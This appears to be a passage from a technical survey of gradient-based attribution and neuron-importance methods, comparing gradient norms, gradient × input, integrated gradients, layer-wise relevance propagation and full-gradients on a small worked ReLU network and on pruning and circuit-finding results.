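*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of language models responsible for a behaviour, describes gradient scores for both activations and weights. Activation scores measure the effect of slightly changing a neuron's value at one input, while weight scores measure the effect of changing the model itself.

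The four inputs to $h_1$ are 2, 1, 1 and 2. The derivatives of $f$ with respect to the incoming weights of $h_1$ are these inputs times 2, or $(4,2,2,4)$. The derivative with respect to its outgoing weight is its activation, 6.

For one input, the two kinds of score rank the active neurons in a fully connected ReLU layer in the same order. A ReLU neuron applies $\max(0,\cdot)$. If it is active and has derivative $g$ and inputs $x$, the gradient of its incoming weights is $g\,x$, with L2 norm $|g|\,\lVert x\rVert_2$. All neurons in the layer receive the same $x$, so the factor $\lVert x\rVert_2$ doesn't change their order.

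A neuron's activation score and the gradient norm of its weights can differ a great deal over several positions. Every position uses the same weights, so the backward pass sums their gradients over positions before the norm is computed. If a neuron has derivatives of 3 and −3 at two positions with identical inputs, its L1 activation score is 6, but the gradient of its weights is zero.

### Adding scores within a layer and across layers

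The gradient with respect to one layer's activations has a separate entry for each neuron at each token position. L1 and squared L2 scores therefore add up across neurons, as they do across tokens.

The layer totals themselves are not comparable. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of one layer's activations with respect to the previous layer's. By the chain rule, the previous layer's gradient is $J^Tg$, so its squared L2 norm is

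$$\lVert J^Tg\rVert_2^2=g^TJJ^Tg .$$

In the toy network, the rows of $J$ are $(2,-1,1,1)$ and $(1,2,1,0)$. With $g=(2,-1)$, the squared norm grows from 5 to 30:

| Layer | Gradient | L1 total | Squared L2 total | Activation × gradient total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $(3,-4,1,2)$ | 10 | 30 | 7 |
| Hidden | $(2,-1)$ | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Output | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The squared total stays the same for every $g$ only if $JJ^T$ is the identity matrix, which means the rows of $J$ have length one and are perpendicular. The L1 total stays the same for every $g$ only if each row has an L1 norm of one and no two neurons depend on the same input. Ordinary layers meet neither condition, so these totals don't show that the input layer matters ten times as much as the output. The total of activation × gradient stays at 7 here because the toy network has no bias terms.

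Adding scores across layers also counts the same paths repeatedly. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) expresses the derivative of one neuron in a ReLU network with respect to an earlier one as a sum over the paths between them on which every neuron is active, where each path contributes the product of its weights. The input $a_1$ has two paths to the output, with products $2\cdot2=4$ and $1\cdot(-1)=-1$, so the output's derivative with respect to $a_1$ is 3. The connection from $h_1$ to the output contributes to the score of $h_1$ and to the scores of the inputs that feed $h_1$. In a deep network, the last connection on a path contributes to the score of every neuron before it on that path.

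The cross-layer total has a meaning if we add a separate nudge to every input and every neuron. The derivatives with respect to these nudges form one gradient, so the additivity proof covers all the layers together. If each nudge can be up to 0.1, the output of the toy network can rise by up to 1.3, of which 1.0 comes from the inputs and 0.3 from the hidden neurons. This could be a sensible way to estimate the effect of rounding errors, which occur in every layer. But the total doesn't divide the output, or its sensitivity to the input, among the layers.

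### Joint relevance and additive relevance

In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) try to score groups of neurons from several layers without this confusion. Their basic unit is a walk, made up of one neuron from each layer, from the input to the output. Each walk gets a share of the prediction. A share may be negative, and the shares add up to one. They compute the shares with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output.

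With the simplest propagation rule, a walk in the toy network contributes its input value times the weights along it:

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through $h_1$ | 8 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Through $h_2$ | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −5 |
| Total | 6 | −4 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Dividing by 7 gives the shares. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares of the walks through it, so $h_1$ gets 12/7 and $h_2$ gets −5/7. Within each layer, these values are additive and sum to one.

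For neurons in different layers, the joint relevance counts only the walks that pass through the chosen set in every chosen layer. The first token consists of $a_1$ and $a_2$, so its joint relevance with $h_1$ is $(8-2)/7=6/7$. Adding the separate relevances of the token and the neuron would give $2/7+12/7=2$, twice the whole prediction, because the sum counts the walks they share twice.

Joint relevance behaves like a joint probability. If no walk has a negative share, requiring the walks to pass through neurons in another layer can lower the value but never raise it. Joint relevance therefore measures how much flows through a particular combination of neurons, and can't divide the prediction among all the neurons in a network.

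Xiong and colleagues define an additive relevance for that purpose. It splits each walk's share equally among the neurons on the walk. A walk in the toy network has three neurons, including the input and output, so the first token and $h_1$ together get $2/3$. The scores of all the neurons in the network sum to one. Additive relevance can compare groups of neurons, but it can't show that one layer matters more than another, because every layer gets the same total (a third in the toy network) whatever the network computes.

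When Xiong and colleagues chose a different set of neurons in VGG16, an image classifier, the joint heatmaps for an example image changed, but the additive heatmaps hardly did. They suggest that the additive score is too broad because it includes walks that pass through only part of the set.

Their main experiments test whether joint relevance predicts interactions. For sets $A$ and $B$ in two layers, they measure

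$$f-f_{\setminus A}-f_{\setminus B}+f_{\setminus A\cup B},$$

where the subscripts show which neurons they removed. This is zero if the effects of removing $A$ and $B$ simply add up. The table gives the correlation of each score with this quantity, or with its three-layer version:

| Neurons scored | Joint relevance | Sum of single-layer relevances | Effect of removing the set |
|---|---|---|---|
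| Digit classifier, two hidden layers | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Digit classifier, input and two hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VGG16, pairs of channels | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| VGG16, pairs of clusters | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The sum of single-layer relevances is the additive relevance multiplied by the number of layers, so both have the same correlations. These show that the additive relevance is a poor guide to interactions, especially between individual channels. Dividing up a prediction is a different task, and the correlations don't measure how well the additive relevance does it.

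Gradient norms can't directly replace the shares, because they have no fixed total in each layer. Xiong and colleagues showed why this matters in a further experiment, where they trained a recurrent network on 100-step sequences in which only step 80 determined the answer. Normalised relevance was highest at step 80, but without normalisation the relevance exploded at the early steps. They suggest that a gradient-based version could score a walk by a higher-order derivative with respect to the neurons on it, but leave this for future work.

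### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

Even within one layer, a neuron's gradient score depends on a scale that has no effect on the model's outputs. Suppose we multiply all the incoming weights of $h_1$ by 10. Because $\max(0,10z)=10\max(0,z)$, its activation rises from 6 to 60. If we also divide its outgoing weight by 10, from 2 to 0.2, the output is still $0.2\cdot60-5=7$. The output is also unchanged at every other input.

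| | $h_1$ before | $h_1$ after | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 60 | 5 |
| Derivative | 2 | 0.2 | −1 |
| L1 score | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Squared score | 4 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Activation × gradient | 12 | 12 | −5 |

The L1 score falls tenfold and the squared score a hundredfold, so $h_1$ drops below $h_2$ under both. Activation × gradient stays the same. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) gives the general form of this operation, in which the neuron's bias, if it has one, grows by the same factor as its incoming weights. We can choose a different factor for each neuron, so we can rank the neurons with nonzero derivatives in any order. Pooling over more texts doesn't prevent this, because each neuron's factor is the same in every text.

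Scores based only on activations have the opposite problem. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that the variance of a neuron's activation grows with the square of the factor, so ranking neurons by variance is just as arbitrary. Multiplying the variance by the squared length of the outgoing weights removes the factor. Gradients with respect to weights also depend on the factor. In the example, the gradients for the incoming weights shrink tenfold, while the gradient for the outgoing weight grows tenfold.

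Many current language models don't use ReLU neurons, but the problem remains. In Llama 3, for example, a neuron's activation is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear function of the input. Multiplying the weights of the linear part by 10 multiplies the activation by 10, and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 undoes this exactly.

Training does favour some scales over others, because it often penalises the sum of the squared weights. For $h_1$ this sum is 11 before the change and about 700 after it. For a fixed function, the penalty is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length, so extreme differences in scale are unlikely in a model trained this way. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) gives some indirect evidence that ordinary training produces usable scales. Its pruning method,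 which rescaling can't affect, only matched the accuracy of pruning by weight size on standard image networks. But comparing gradient norms across neurons still relies on a property of training, and a rescaled copy of the same model would give a different ranking.

### Predicting the effect of removing a neuron

Pruning removes neurons or weights from a trained network to reduce computation. It is a direct test of neuron scores, because one can remove a neuron and measure how much performance drops.

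Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, scored feature maps in image networks. A feature map contains the activations of one filter at every position in the image, much as a neuron in a language model has an activation at every token. To first order, setting an activation $h_m$ to zero changes the loss $C$ by $-h_m\,\partial C/\partial h_m$. For a map with $M$ positions, they used

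$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}h_m\frac{\partial C}{\partial h_m}\right|,$$

averaged over examples. Positive and negative terms within an image can cancel, which is reasonable because pruning removes the whole map at once. The absolute value stops examples from cancelling each other. Without it the average would tend to zero as training converges, since at a minimum of the loss there is no first-order gain from changing the weights.

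They then removed each of the 4,224 feature maps in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise bird species, one at a time, and recorded the absolute change in loss. The rank correlation between the score and this change averaged 0.73 within single layers (1 would mean that both rank the feature maps in the same order), but was only 0.14 across all layers together. Dividing each score by the L2 norm of all the scores in its layer raised the correlation across all layers to 0.73.

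The factor $1/M$ is one likely reason for the poor raw result. The estimated effect of removing a map is the sum over its positions, not the mean, and the first layers of VGG-16 have 256 times as many positions as the last. Normalising within each layer removes this factor. Normalisation was less successful for AlexNet, an older image network trained on ImageNet. It raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.55, but plain weight size reached 0.67 without normalisation.

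The choice of normaliser also matters. If every neuron in two layers scores 1, dividing by the L2 norm gives each neuron 0.5 in a layer of four but 0.1 in a layer of a hundred. Dividing by the layer's mean gives them all 1. Paik, Oh and colleagues chose the mean for this reason in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Neuron-level Plasticity Control* (2019), where they used the scores to slow learning in neurons that mattered for earlier tasks. After training on a second task, the activations of the most important tenth of the neurons they examined had changed by 0.094 on average, compared with 0.667 for the least important tenth. Scores normalised in either way can't show that a whole layer is dispensable, because both methods treat layers as about equally important.

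### Squaring a sum or summing squares

Three years later, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, moved from activations to weights and tried to predict the squared change in loss. For a filter with weights $w_s$ and loss gradients $g_s$, they considered two scores:

$$\Big(\sum_s g_sw_s\Big)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_s(g_sw_s)^2 .$$

Suppose the products $g_sw_s$ are 3 and −3 for one filter and 2 and 1 for another. Squaring the sums gives 0 and 9, but summing the squares gives 18 and 5, so the two scores rank the filters in opposite orders. Removing a whole filter sets all its weights to zero together, so the first-order change in the loss is the sum of the products. The squared sum is then the right estimate, though it isn't additive across weights. The sum of squares is additive, but it doesn't account for the cancellation. Squared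 gradient scores have the same problem when several coordinates move together.

A simple way to compute the squared sum is to multiply the neuron's output by a gate whose value is 1, differentiate with respect to the gate, and square the result. In the toy network, with $f$ in place of the loss, the derivative for a gate on $h_1$ is activation × gradient, or 12, which equals the sum of the products for the incoming weights, $8-2+2+4$. The squared sum is 144, while the sum of squares is 88.

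In practice, Molchanov and colleagues found that the squared sum could correlate very poorly with the true effect when a filter had many weights, because the average gradients tend to zero at the end of training. They therefore summed squares when working directly with weights, and used the squared sum for gates. These are the rank correlations with the measured effect of removing each filter, across all layers of three ImageNet classifiers:

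| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, averaged over a batch and then squared | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| Gate, squared for each example | 0.944 | 0.982 | 0.944 |
| Sum of squares over weights | 0.874 | 0.983 | 0.817 |
| Weight size | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |
| Their 2016 criterion | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |

The gates generally did best, but gate scores and weight scores differ in more than where the squaring happens. The gates come after batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's outputs to a standard mean and spread over the batch, and so they include that step's own parameters. In the first layers of the blocks of a smaller network, moving the gates to just before batch normalisation lowered the correlation from 0.955 to 0.275. This is probably because normalisation undoes any small change in the gate, so the derivative summed over the batch is close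 to zero even for an important filter.

Pruning with gates after normalisation cut ResNet-101's computation by 40% and its parameters by 30%, while its error rose only from 22.63% to 22.65%. This pruning took place in small steps, with further training and new scores in between. Removing 10,000 neurons at once and then retraining gave an error of 25.3%, compared with 24.6% for a similar network pruned in steps. Removing some neurons changes how much the others matter, so scores from the original network become less accurate as pruning proceeds.

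### Small gradients and large contributions

Multiplying by the activation doesn't help when the derivative at the current value is misleading. Suppose a neuron $h$ has the value 3 and the output is $\min(1,h)$. Both the derivative and activation × gradient are zero, but removing the neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, made this argument about pruning, using gradients of a neuron's weights. A neuron with a small gradient may still contribute strongly if its weights are large, and its gradient may grow as the weights shrink towards zero. They observed such increases in a ResNet-56 image classifier. Their own score reduces the weights in steps and adds up the gradient norm, multiplied by the size of the weights, along the way. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after pruning without further training, starting from 93.5%:

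| Parameters removed | Weight size | Gradient norm | Weight size × gradient norm | Gradient norm, summed along the way | Their product, summed along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 42.4% | 77.7% | 92.4% | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| 85% | 19.1% | 28.3% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 77.2% | 85.4% |

The gradient norm is better than weight size, but multiplying the two makes a large difference at 85% removal. At 90% removal, all three scores that use only the starting point fall to chance, which is 10% accuracy because the dataset has ten classes. This is strong evidence against using the gradient norm to decide which neurons are safe to remove, at least in this network. However, the result concerns weight gradients, so it doesn't directly test scores based on activations.

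For activations, the corresponding remedy is to average the derivative as the neuron moves from zero to its actual value, then multiply the average by that value. In the $\min(1,h)$ example, the average derivative is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct effect of 1. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) scores neurons in language models this way. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) uses an earlier variant called conductance, which moves the network's input instead of the neuron and measures how much of the resulting change in the output passes through the neuron.

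### Circuits in the neuron basis

Recent work on language models also tends to combine the gradient with the activation. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which searches for groups of neurons that work together, compared several ways of selecting neurons. The absolute activation times the absolute gradient did best on the paper's coverage measure, at 9.94%, ahead of a version that used the gradient alone. Three scores that used activations without gradients reached 2.5% to 2.7%.

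In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, which are small sets of connected components that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. They used the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B directly. Many researchers had assumed that single neurons were too hard to interpret for this, and had trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to split activations into cleaner features. The main test was subject–verb agreement, using pairs of phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should be followed by "are" and "is".

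RelP scores a neuron by multiplying its change in activation between the two sentences by a modified gradient of the logit difference. If a neuron has an activation of 5 in both sentences, it scores zero, however large its gradient. The modified backward pass treats attention weights, normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each gate as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. For a product such as $2\cdot3=6$, ordinary gradient × input gives $2\cdot3+3\cdot2=12$, so halving gives the correct total of 6.

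To test a circuit, they replaced all the activations outside it with their averages over a dataset, and compared the logit difference with the full model's. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. When they removed these neurons instead, little of the behaviour remained. RelP did better than averaging gradients over ten steps in almost all settings, and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

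The choice of unit mattered at least as much as the choice of score. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the layer's output, where the outgoing weights have mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special role that the output axes lack. The objection that a rotation can change L1 scores is therefore weaker for neurons than for embeddings.

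They also scored the connections between neurons, where paths through other neurons again cause difficulties. One version of RelP measured a neuron's total effect on a later neuron, including paths through the neurons in between. Another blocked those paths to measure only the direct effect. The direct version found better circuits and recovered over 80% of the behaviour with about 100,000 connections.

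In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of them by hand and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. This confirms that the score found neurons with real effects, although the researchers' expectations may have influenced which 23 they picked.

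*Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes it as typical to produce a first ranking with gradients and then check it with interventions. The advantage of RelP's modified gradient is less clear for larger components. On a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and layers, RelP's average error for Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as for a simpler method that multiplies the change in activation by the ordinary gradient. Both methods include the activation, so their equal errors don't support using the gradient norm alone.

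## Explaining the derivative and explaining the prediction

The squared derivatives of the toy network's four inputs add up to 30, but its output is 7. Montavon and colleagues regard this kind of mismatch as a basic limit of gradient scores. Their reasoning amounts to this argument:

1. An explanation of a prediction accounts for its value, $f(x)$.
2. Squared-gradient scores add up to $\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2^2$.
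3. That total does not determine $f(x)$.
4. Therefore squared-gradient scores do not explain the prediction. They explain how the output varies near $x$.

Their example is a network that detects cars. Gradient scores show what would make an image more or less of a car, but the user probably wanted to know what makes it a car. If a lamp post hides part of the car, for instance, the lamp post's pixels could get high scores because changing them might make the car easier to recognise.

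Premise 2 is an identity, and the same argument works for L1 scores, which add up to the gradient's L1 norm. Premise 3 is true because adding 100 to the output changes $f(x)$ but none of the derivatives. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to question premise 1. But even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that gradient scores rank tokens wrongly, since scores that divide up the wrong quantity could still put the tokens in the right order.

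### Where the scores and the contributions differ

For $f=a+b$ at the point $(0.9,\,0.5)$, both derivatives are 1, so both inputs score 1 under L1 and under squared L2. Compared with an input of $(0,0)$, however, $a$ contributes 0.9 to the output and $b$ contributes 0.5. The gradient scores would be the same at any other point.

In 2019, Arras and colleagues tested this case by training 50 tiny recurrent networks to find two numbers in a longer sequence and add them. The right scores were therefore the two numbers themselves, and gradient × input correlated with them at more than 0.999. Arras and colleagues left squared gradients out of the results because they performed poorly. Squared gradients were bound to perform poorly, since a network that adds correctly has a derivative of 1 for each number, whatever the number is.

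A function saturates when an input has already had its full effect and further increases change nothing. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, discuss a standard example:

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x).$$

The function $\min(1,x)$ from the neuron example in the previous section can be written with a ReLU. At $x=2$ its derivative and the score are both 0, although raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

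Saturation changes a ranking only when it affects some inputs more than others. If we add a second input to the example, $f(x,y)=1-\max(0,1-x)+0.1y$, then at $(2,1)$ $x$ contributes 1 and $y$ contributes 0.1, but their L1 scores are 0 and 0.1.

Scores can also jump where the output barely changes. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ equals 1.01 at both $(1.01,\,1)$ and $(1,\,1.01)$, but the whole score shifts from the first input to the second. Montavon and colleagues observed similar jumps when they slid a handwritten digit across the input of an image classifier.

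*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) looked for the problem in a large image network. For a photograph of a camera, most of the high-gradient pixels lay outside the camera, even after part of the image was removed. This result is suggestive, but it comes from only one photograph, and the paper also raises the possibility that such pixels matter to the network's internal computation.

Biases are another source of mismatch. Suppose we give $h_1$ in the toy network a bias of −1, so that its activation falls from 6 to 5 and the output from 7 to 5. The derivatives stay the same, so the gradient scores do too. Adding a constant to the final output doesn't change them either, and Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that gradient scores fail a basic sanity check, namely that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation.

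The bias in the final output is weaker evidence than the bias of $h_1$, though. It adds the same constant for every input, so no token is responsible for it and a token score can reasonably ignore it. The bias of $h_1$, however, changes how much the output rises when the inputs go from zero to their present values. The output at zero is 0 with or without this bias, but the rise is 5 with it and 7 without it, so a score that explains the rise has to subtract 2 somewhere.

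### Support and opposition

Norms also discard the signs of the derivatives, so they can't show whether an input increases or decreases the output. For this reason, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient of a simple attention model, and a further simplification of it shows how the sign gets lost. With one attention head, the output is

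$$f=\sum_t\alpha_t\,w\cdot v_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention paid to token $t$, $v_t$ is a vector computed linearly from its embedding, and $w$ holds the final weights. If we treat the attention weights as constants, the gradient for token $t$ is $\alpha_t$ times a vector that is the same for all tokens. Its norm therefore ranks the tokens by attention alone. Two tokens that each receive attention of 0.3, with $w\cdot v_t$ equal to 2 and −2, contribute 0.6 and −0.6 but have the same norm. Gradient × input gives exactly 0.6 and −0.6.

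The full gradient has a second term because changing a token also changes how much attention it gets. That term can separate the two norms, but both remain unsigned.

In an unsigned ranking, words that oppose the class can score as high as words that support it. The lowest-ranked words are therefore more likely to be fillers such as "the" than evidence against the class, as Arras and colleagues point out.

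### The unassigned part of the output

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, worked out how much of the output squared gradients leave unexplained. They compare $x$ with a nearby point a tiny step downhill, $\xi=x-\delta\,\nabla f(x)$. If the function is linear between the two points, then

$$f(x)=f(\xi)+\delta\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 .$$

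The squared derivatives divide only the small rise in $f$ from $\xi$ to $x$ among the coordinates and leave the rest of the output, $f(\xi)$, unassigned. For the toy network without biases and $\delta=0.01$, the four coordinates get 0.09, 0.16, 0.01 and 0.04, which total 0.3, leaving 6.7 unassigned. Only the relative sizes of such scores are meaningful.

If we take a longer step, however, with $\delta=7/30$, the toy network stays linear until its output reaches exactly 0. The squared derivatives times $7/30$ then add up to 7, the whole output. So squared gradients divide up the whole output if the function is linear as far as the nearest input with an output of zero. The objection therefore doesn't hold in every case, but a deep network is unlikely to stay linear over such a distance.

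The 2015 paper tested several scores on a small network that detects a digit next to a distractor digit. All of them assigned most of the score to the target digit. Squared gradients also assigned a considerable amount to the image border, which held no information. A score based on the gradient at the nearest point where the network's output is almost zero gave cleaner heatmaps, but its total was well below the network's output for the image.

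### When sensitivity is the right quantity

The first premise of the argument assumes that the user wants to know where the output came from. Ancona and colleagues describe a case in which there are two sensible questions. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2 .$$

Suppose the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The first contributes \$105,000 to the final capital and the second \$10,000. But the next dollar should go into the second, because its derivative is nearly ten times as large. Deciding where to invest therefore requires the derivatives, while explaining where the capital came from requires the contributions.

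Many uses of gradients in earlier sections call for explaining the derivative. A lake manager who can reduce phosphorus slightly wants to know how algae will respond, and someone checking a classifier for adversarial weaknesses wants to know which small changes alter its output most. The case for gradients is weaker for words, which can't change slightly. The response to a tiny change in a word's embedding is mainly useful as a clue to something else, such as the effect of deleting or replacing the word.

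Another advantage of derivatives is that they don't depend on where an input's scale has its zero. Suppose a model's output is twice the water temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20 °C, multiplying the derivative by the input gives 40. If the same model receives the temperature in kelvins, its output is still 40, but the product is about 586 and a bias adds about −546. The derivative is 2 in both cases. Dividing an output among inputs requires deciding what counts as an absent input, and for temperature there is no obvious answer.

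### Gradient × input

Gradient × input is the easiest way to get contributions from a gradient. In Montavon and colleagues' interpretation, a feature gets a nonzero score $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ only if it is present and the model reacts to it. The scores add up to $\nabla f(x)\cdot x$, and the method needs only the usual forward and backward pass.

The total equals the output exactly when scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so that $f(kx)=k\,f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ at $k=1$ gives

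$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=f(x).$$

In a ReLU network without biases, the scores add up to the output. The toy network's scores of 6, −4, 1 and 4 add up to its output of 7. Adding a bias of −1 on $h_1$ lowers the output to 5 but leaves the scores unchanged, so they no longer add up to the output.

Normalisation can break the equality completely. Many language models apply RMSNorm to the final hidden state before computing the logits, which makes the logits independent of the hidden state's length. Then $f(kx)=f(x)$, and the same differentiation gives a total of 0 whatever the logit is, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RelP, the neuron score from the previous section, avoids this by treating the normalisation factor as a constant.

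Gradient × input also gives the saturated input a score of 0, just as activation × gradient did for the saturated neuron.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), apply to a whole input the averaging that the previous section described for a single neuron. The user chooses a reference input $x'$, usually called a baseline, and the method averages the derivatives on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

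$$IG_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\Big)\,d\alpha .$$

In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the average derivative is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. This is conservation, which papers on integrated gradients usually call completeness. It holds because, by the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the path is the sum over $i$ of $(x_i-x_i')$ times the derivative with respect to $x_i$, and integrating this rate gives the total change. In the toy network with the bias, the baseline of zero gives scores of about 4.67, −3.67, 0.67 and 3.33, which add up to the output of 5. The first token's scores sum to 1 and the second's to 4, compared with 2 and 5 under gradient × input. The bias delays the activation of $h_1$ until a sixth of the way along the path, and in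 this example the delay lowers each token's total by 1.

Integrated gradients need one forward and one backward pass for each step of the numerical average. By one count in the discussion under Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending the method for scoring connections inside networks, removing each connection between two layers of $d$ features takes $d^2$ forward passes. Integrated gradients need $d$ times the number of steps. With 1,000 features and ten steps, that is 10,000 pairs of forward and backward passes instead of a million forward passes. For a single connection, removing it takes less computation.

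The main difficulty is choosing the baseline. For $f=a+b$ at $(0.9,\,0.5)$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives the scores 0.9 and 0.5, but a baseline of $(0.5,\,0.5)$ gives 0.4 and 0. So the judgment that the gradient scores were wrong here, and by how much, assumed a zero baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image or an embedding of zeros, and notes that one can usually find a baseline with an output near zero. But an embedding of zeros generally doesn't represent any word, so the network's behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it handles a missing word.

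Apollo Research had no principled way to choose a baseline. Zero is awkward for layers whose output isn't zero when their input is. The average activation over a dataset is awkward too, because feeding one layer's average into the next doesn't usually produce the next layer's average, so the scores would no longer add up consistently from layer to layer.

Several papers defend integrated gradients by listing properties that any good score should have and proving that no other method has them all. One property is that networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. Apollo Research adds the condition that if we rotate a layer's axes so that its activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis should get all of the score. Among methods that average derivatives along paths from the baseline on which no coordinate reverses direction, only integrated gradients, which uses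 the straight path, meets this condition.

These proofs don't remove the need for judgement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. None establishes which baseline to use.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Montavon and colleagues compare layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards to the inputs, to an electrical circuit, where the current entering each junction equals the current leaving it. If $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ adds to the weighted sum in neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias, the basic rule is

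$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}+b_j}\,R_j .$$

In practice one adds a small number $\epsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which gives the ε-rule. The input scores add up to $f(x)$, minus what the biases and $\epsilon$ absorb. Computing them takes one forward pass and one modified backward pass.

Ancona and colleagues show that the ε-rule is gradient × input with one change. Where backpropagation multiplies by the slope of a nonlinear function, LRP multiplies by the function's output divided by its input. For an active ReLU neuron both numbers are 1, so the two methods give identical scores in a ReLU network, and LRP also gives 0 in the saturation example. For a sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the slope at $z=0.01$ is about 0.25, but the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to produce meaningful scores in networks with sigmoids.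 DeepLIFT, a related method, uses the change in output divided by the change in input, both measured from a baseline. Its scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ unless the network multiplies activations together.

Other LRP rules divide the same output differently. One of them passes relevance only along positive contributions. In the toy network without biases, $h_1$ raises the output and $h_2$ lowers it, so $h_1$ receives all 7. Of the inputs to $h_1$, $a_1$ adds 4, $b_1$ adds 1 and $b_2$ adds 2, and these are their scores. We now have several ways of dividing the output between the two tokens:

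| Way of dividing the output | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, or the ε-rule | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Positive contributions only | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Squared gradients times 7/30 | 5.83 | 1.17 | 7 |
| Equal shares for all coordinates | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

All four conserve the output, but they don't agree on which token matters more.

The 2015 paper explains many of these rules as the result of choosing, at each neuron, an input where the neuron's relevance would be zero and expanding the function around that point. Each way of choosing the point gives a propagation rule. If any point is allowed, the nearest one gives shares proportional to the squared weights, which for a linear function without a nonlinear step are the shares in the third row of the table. If the inputs can't be negative, a different choice gives the rule for positive contributions. Propagation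 rules replace one choice of baseline with a choice at every neuron. Montavon and colleagues describe the earlier choice of rules as mainly heuristic.

A poorly chosen rule for dividing relevance can send most of it to inputs that don't determine the answer. In some recurrent networks, a gate (a number between 0 and 1) multiplies a signal to control how much of it gets through. Arras and colleagues compared several ways of dividing relevance between gate and signal in an addition test. When the signal received all of it, 99.95% of the relevance, in absolute value, reached the two numbers that determined the answer. When gate and signal shared it in proportion to their values, only 18% did, although both rules conserve relevance.

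LRP scores also depend on how the network is implemented. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), LRP and DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Gradient norms and integrated gradients give the same scores for both, because they depend only on the function.

### Full-gradients and the missing biases

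Srinivas and Fleuret keep the ordinary gradient and account for the biases separately. In a ReLU network with biases $b$, the output is exactly

$$f(x)=\nabla_x f\cdot x+\nabla_b f\cdot b .$$

The proof treats each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. Scaling these extra inputs along with the real ones scales the output by the same factor, so the result for networks without biases applies. For the toy network with a bias of −1 on $h_1$, the input scores are still 6, −4, 1 and 4. The bias score is its derivative times its value, $2\cdot(-1)=-2$, so the total is 5.

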